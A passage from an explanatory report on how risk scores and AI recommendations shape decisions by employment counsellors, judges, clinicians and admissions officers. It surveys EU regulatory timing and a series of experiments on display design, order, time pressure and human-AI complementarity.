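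These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment and access to essential public services. Software that routes jobseekers to public services probably belongs on the list. However, the Act doesn't count software as AI if it only applies rules written by people, so a points questionnaire like Poland's might not be covered. *When is a decision automated?* argues more broadly that the legal categories fail to capture the variety of tools that assist people without replacing them.

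The GDPR may change too, since the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations to take at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Until then, Article 22 remains the main test.

The two laws can lead to different conclusions about the same office. Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, such as overriding a score, and sets no minimum for how often they should do it. A system with a clear explanation and a working override button could comply even if counsellors never used the button. Under the SCHUFA test, the score could count as an automated decision if counsellors never overrode it.

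### What counsellors would have to do

A counsellor can add to a forecast only if she looks for what it leaves out. In Austria that meant asking about debt, housing, addiction, motivation and the details of a person's qualifications, and checking the ten recorded facts for mistakes. She would do this best before she sees the forecast. The Douglas County teams decided before they saw the score and then mostly defended their decisions, which weakened the score's influence. That makes it harder to get staff to use a good score, but it helps make sure that a person decides.

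The counsellor also needs time to correct forecasts. Suppose she sees 12 people a day, the forecast puts 2 of them in the wrong group, and justifying each correction takes 15 minutes. Correcting both takes half an hour, and if the office has not planned for this, she must take the time from other clients or let the mistakes stand. Asking her for a short reason when she accepts a forecast, at least in a random sample of cases, would make the effort of accepting and correcting more equal.

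Supervisors can discourage or encourage corrections. Polish counsellors reportedly worried about what supervisors would think if they changed a profile, whereas Austria's AMS planned to look for counsellors who made too few corrections. The Austrian approach is better suited to real review, but counsellors who know that the office counts corrections may make a few harmless ones to look independent. Supervisors would learn more by reading a sample of cases than by counting corrections.

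Jobseekers are the best source of missing facts, and they need to know which group they were placed in, the main reasons for it and how to object. Polish offices hid the questions, and the Eticas Foundation notes that jobseekers received no explanation of the result. Austrian counsellors would have had to discuss the forecast with jobseekers and record any disagreement. That record is of little use unless someone who can change the group reads it.

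That power also has to cover the services themselves. If a counsellor may dispute the forecast but cannot offer someone in the low group a specialist course, her review changes only the label. An office worried about cost could give each counsellor a fixed number of exceptions, as in the model of scarce housing described earlier.

Counsellors would also need to learn whether their corrections were right. Employment offices can check this more easily than courts, because they usually record whether a person found work. But they don't know whether the same person would have found work with the other group's services. An office with 50 course places and 200 suitable applicants from the low group could assign the places by lottery, then compare how many applicants found work with and without a place. After a few rounds, it would know whether keeping this group out of expensive training saves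 money or denies people like the welder training that would help them find work.

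## Experiments on how a score is shown

An experiment can vary what appears on the screen and keep everything else the same, as the Vanderbilt trial did when it compared a pop-up with a passive icon. Most such experiments use written cases for which the researchers already have a right answer, so they can count mistakes that a court or hotline would never discover.

### A number can change how much risk counts

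Green and Chen found that a score can change the weight people give to risk as well as their estimate of it. To separate these effects, they had some online participants estimate the risk for each defendant or loan applicant, and others decide whether to release the defendant or grant the loan. About half of each group saw a score, shown as a percentage in steps of ten with no advice attached. The researchers took the first group's average estimate as the risk that the second group perceived. Asking the second group to estimate risk as well would have made all of them think about it.

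In the loan task, the score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Participants still rejected about 23% of applicants, compared with 22% without the score, although the lower estimates alone would have reduced rejections to about 15%. An applicant whom participants thought 30% likely to default had a 9% chance of rejection without the score and a 19% chance with it.

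In the bail task, seeing a score made participants' decisions depend more strongly on risk. The chance of detention fell by about 6 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and rose by about 9 points at 60%. Participants rated Black defendants as riskier on average, so this change widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points, by the researchers' estimate. Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see one.

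### A number, a category or a recommendation

Staff often want to know what they should do in response to a score. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an emergency physician said that a "medium risk" label would only raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?"

The researchers then tested two displays on 35 clinicians, who worked through 12 cases of injured children against a countdown clock. The clinicians decided whether each child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display summarised the findings as they came in. The other also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end, and the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 80% higher with the recommendation than with no display, and 26% higher with the summary alone. Chance could explain the 26% increase and the difference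 between the two displays.

The recommendation itself may have caused little of the gain, since it mostly served as a check on a decision that the clinician had already made. In a third of the decisions, clinicians moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Correct recommendations led them to switch from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of 306 decisions, and wrong recommendations led them to switch to a wrong answer in 2 of 102.

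In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of advice. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. Each physician saw one form of advice and decided one case without any.

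| What physicians saw | Chose a treatment the experts rated optimal | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, although it was right less than a third of the time. Only its lead over advice on which options to avoid was clearly larger than chance would produce, and no form of advice was significantly better than no advice.

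Physicians seem to have used the recommendation as a starting point. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one side and drugs on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment next to it on the grid 39% of the time, compared with 26% without advice. When it was good, that share fell from 49% without advice to 21% with it. They also copied the recommendation more often than they chose the same treatment without advice, and did so about equally whether it was good or poor.

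An adherence rate would count choosing a neighbouring treatment as rejecting the advice, even if the advice had shaped the choice. But a hotline screener who can only screen a report in or out has no neighbouring option, so she may not be able to correct bad advice this way.

### The cost of departing from advice

Kentucky's judges changed their bail decisions when a recommendation was added to a score that many of them already used. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a general model of how this can happen. A judge chooses between a safe action, jail, and a risky one, release. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble carries a loss of *a*, and releasing someone who then offends or misses court carries a loss of *b*. If these are the only losses, the judge should release a defendant whenever the probability of trouble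 is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The model adds a further penalty, *d*, which the judge bears personally if a release goes wrong after the tool recommended jail. It could represent an audit, bad press or stronger regret. The cut-off for release then falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*).

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *d* is 5. The cut-off is 20% without the personal cost and 10% with it. After considering everything, including the recommendation, a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15%. Release has an expected cost to the public of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, and jail has an expected cost of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so release is better. But the judge's own expected cost of release is 0.15 × (4 + 5) = 1.35, so the judge chooses jail. The same happens to every defendant whose risk the judge puts between 10% and 20%.

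The larger *d* is, the stronger the judge's private information must be to affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some settings any recommendation, however designed, leads to worse decisions than giving no recommendation. Without the personal penalty, a recommendation that the judge interprets correctly can never make decisions worse.

Under this model, a tool could be improved in two ways. If judges are afraid to override a jail recommendation, the tool should recommend jail less often, even in some cases where its own information slightly favors jail. It could also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, leaving the judge free to use information the tool lacks. People may also treat a bare score as a recommendation, so McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in borderline cases too. This discards some information, so it helps only if the gain outweighs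 that loss.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a test of a related idea in an online hiring game. Some players received recommendations based on the algorithm's best predictions. Others received recommendations that concentrated on what players were unlikely to know already. The second group did better than the first, and better than either players or the algorithm alone. The result supports designing advice around what a person is unlikely to know, but it provides little evidence about the personal consequences of ignoring advice, because players had little to fear from doing so.

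### Before or after a first judgement

Teams in Douglas County, who saw the score last, mostly defended the decision they had already made. Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* also saw the tool's answer last, after diagnosing ear diseases from images, but they usually switched to it when it differed from their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the tool's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they adopted the tool's in 79% of these. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

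Professors switched 66% of the time, compared with 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected the tool's answer, their final diagnosis was right more often, in 11 of 26 cases compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents.

Clinicians were usually right to accept the advice, because 96% of the answers they accepted were correct. The Douglas County teams also had more reason to keep their own decisions, since several colleagues had just debated the case and reached an agreement. Their score predicted foster care, which was only indirectly related to the decision they had to make.

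*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders by randomly assigning 70 US physicians to consult a chatbot either from the start of each diagnostic case or only after answering it themselves. Physicians scored 85% when the chatbot came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who answered first had scored 75% before consulting it. The chatbot-first group did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

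The chatbot scored nearly 90% alone, so whichever order moved physicians closer to its answers would tend to look better. That order might do harm with a tool less accurate than the staff. Judging from the transcripts, the chatbot's second opinion was also not fully independent, because physicians had pasted in their own answers with the case. A risk score computed only from records would not have this problem.

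The effect of order is clearer among lay participants. In the shopping experiment *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary changed people's opinions of a product more when they read it before other customers' reviews than after.

### Prompts to think first

Asking people for a first judgement is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes them reason about a case before they can accept advice. Sivaraman and colleagues' lists of options had the same purpose, since a physician who is shown several options, or only a list of what to avoid, still has to choose.

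The lists did not help physicians resist poor advice. Those who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, with no significant difference between good and poor options. One physician complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Among those who saw options to avoid, 23 wrote that they would rather know what to do. Seven physicians said the advice made them think harder about the patient, five of whom had seen the single recommendation. These comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that a more complicated display can use up attention it is meant to direct to the patient.

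People can also skip the forced step. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 6 of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure, for example by giving the chatbot the case without their own answers. Excluding those six, physicians took about a minute and a half longer per case when they had to answer first.

### Time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with estimates from a tool, and half of the images in each round had a time limit. Their estimates were more accurate with the tool. But in 7% of the assessments with the tool, an expert who had been right alone followed the tool's wrong estimate and gave a wrong answer.

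The researchers judged an answer by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In their analysis, the tool's estimate counted nearly as much toward the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. If an expert first says 20% and the tool says 40%, a final answer near 30% would cross the 25% threshold. No group repeated the task without the tool, so some of the reversals may have been ordinary variation.

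The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger and increased the influence of the tool's number. More experienced experts relied on the number less.

Other work suggests that hurried people stick to whatever came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* summarises three experiments with non-experts. In one, participants with less time were less likely to depart from a wrong prediction shown at the start. In another, they were less likely to accept advice that came after their first answer. In the third, participants under time pressure answered faster when advice came at the start, with about the same accuracy. Hurried staff may therefore follow a score's errors if they see it first, and ignore useful advice if they see it after making a judgement.

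### People with a tool against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment included people working alone, the tool alone and people using the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare unlike tasks. On average, people using a tool did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the tool. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be about 6 points and 2 points.

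How well people and the tool did together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the tool was better, the combination did worse than the tool alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Two experiments by one team show this contrast, using the same design and a tool with the same accuracy.

| Task | People alone | Tool alone | Together |
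|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the mid-Atlantic bail judges, most of whom did worse than the tool and overrode it badly.

Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most frontline staff with a risk score do. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination performed slightly better, though that gain could be due to chance.

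Comparing people who use a tool with the better of people alone and the tool alone is a demanding test. Researchers identify the better one from the results, so a lucky score by either raises the bar. An agency that must leave the final decision to a person may care more about how much better people do with the tool than without it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with AI agents that search for new studies and extract their results. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with a tool again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the tool, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The agents included only experiments with generative AI and excluded simple predictive models, so these figures do not directly measure risk scores.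 They do show that the same pattern appears with newer tools.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. This finding fits Grimon and Mills's explanation of how the score helped teams in their Colorado trial.

### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Designers often add an explanation to help staff spot bad advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explaining the advice nor stating the tool's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

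Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think feedback may explain these mixed results. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions where participants learned the right answer after deciding. When participants received both explanations and feedback, people and tool together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, but with explanations and no feedback they did worse by 0.31.

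People who never learn whether the advice was right cannot tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. But the favourable figure is based on only 24 results, its margin of error includes zero, and none of the studies randomly varied feedback. If feedback does make explanations more useful, they should help more on a hospital ward, where staff soon learn whether a patient had sepsis, than at a hotline, where screeners almost never learn what happened to the child.

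A single score also hides the fact that another model of similar accuracy might have scored the same person differently, and a confidence level may not capture this uncertainty. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether such differences affect decisions at a selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, so if one model gave a 6 and the other an 8, officers were equally likely to see either.

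Among applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of the others. Chance could easily explain the gap. The true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to an increase of about one percentage point, which would mean about a quarter more offers for these applicants. The officers could read recommendation letters that the models lacked, and no score automatically advanced or rejected anyone. Every application came with a score, so the experiment cannot show whether having one changed how officers read the files.

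### Repeated exposure

The typical study that Berger and colleagues examined was one session with about 30 cases, as many patients as a triage nurse sees in about two hours.

Wang and Baiocchi define the effects a longer trial should measure. Suppose that six months into a trial, staff who have never had the tool decide 70% of cases correctly. Staff who receive it that day get 76% right, staff who have had it throughout get 72%, and staff who have just lost it get 67%. The immediate effect, which is all a one-session experiment would find, is a gain of 6 points. The habituation effect, which is the change that comes with use, is a loss of 4 points, so the overall gain is only 2. The skilling effect, which compares staff who have just lost the tool with staff who never had it, is a loss of 3 points.

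Experience with a tool can also improve decisions. Berger and colleagues analyzed individual decisions from three studies and found that participants learned to follow a better tool over time only if they received informative signals about its quality.

### From volunteers to staff with caseloads

Green and Chen defend experiments with lay participants as a way to catch problems before an agency adopts a tool. They cite evidence that judges and financial professionals share many of laypeople's biases, and that the results of earlier experiments like theirs matched how judges behaved in practice. This is a fair reason to take seriously their warning about the weight given to risk, but a weaker reason to expect an effect of the same size among staff, especially as the admissions officers hardly responded to a higher or lower score.

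Online tasks probably understate what staff can add. In the bail task, participants saw seven facts about each defendant. The model used five of them, and the other two were race and gender. Participants therefore had almost nothing they could legitimately use that the model lacked, whereas a hotline screener hears the caller and can ask questions.

These tasks probably also understate how much a recommendation or default influences frontline decisions, because volunteers can disagree without having to persuade a supervisor, record a reason or worry about news coverage.

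Studies with professionals solve some of these problems, but most are small, and their results depend on the cases that researchers choose. The trauma study focused on borderline patients, and the sepsis study on complex ones where the advice was usually poor. Neither can show how often staff would follow bad advice in an ordinary week, when most cases are easier and the tool is right more often. Results also depend on participants' experience. Experienced pathologists relied less on the tool, and in the 2026 meta-analysis, paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

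An agency can answer many of these questions by running trials with its own staff. Lee and colleagues' design is useful because it randomises between two defensible scores, so nobody receives one that the researchers know to be worse. A hotline could randomise between two defensible displays, such as a number and a recommendation based on it, and run the trial long enough for the novelty to wear off.
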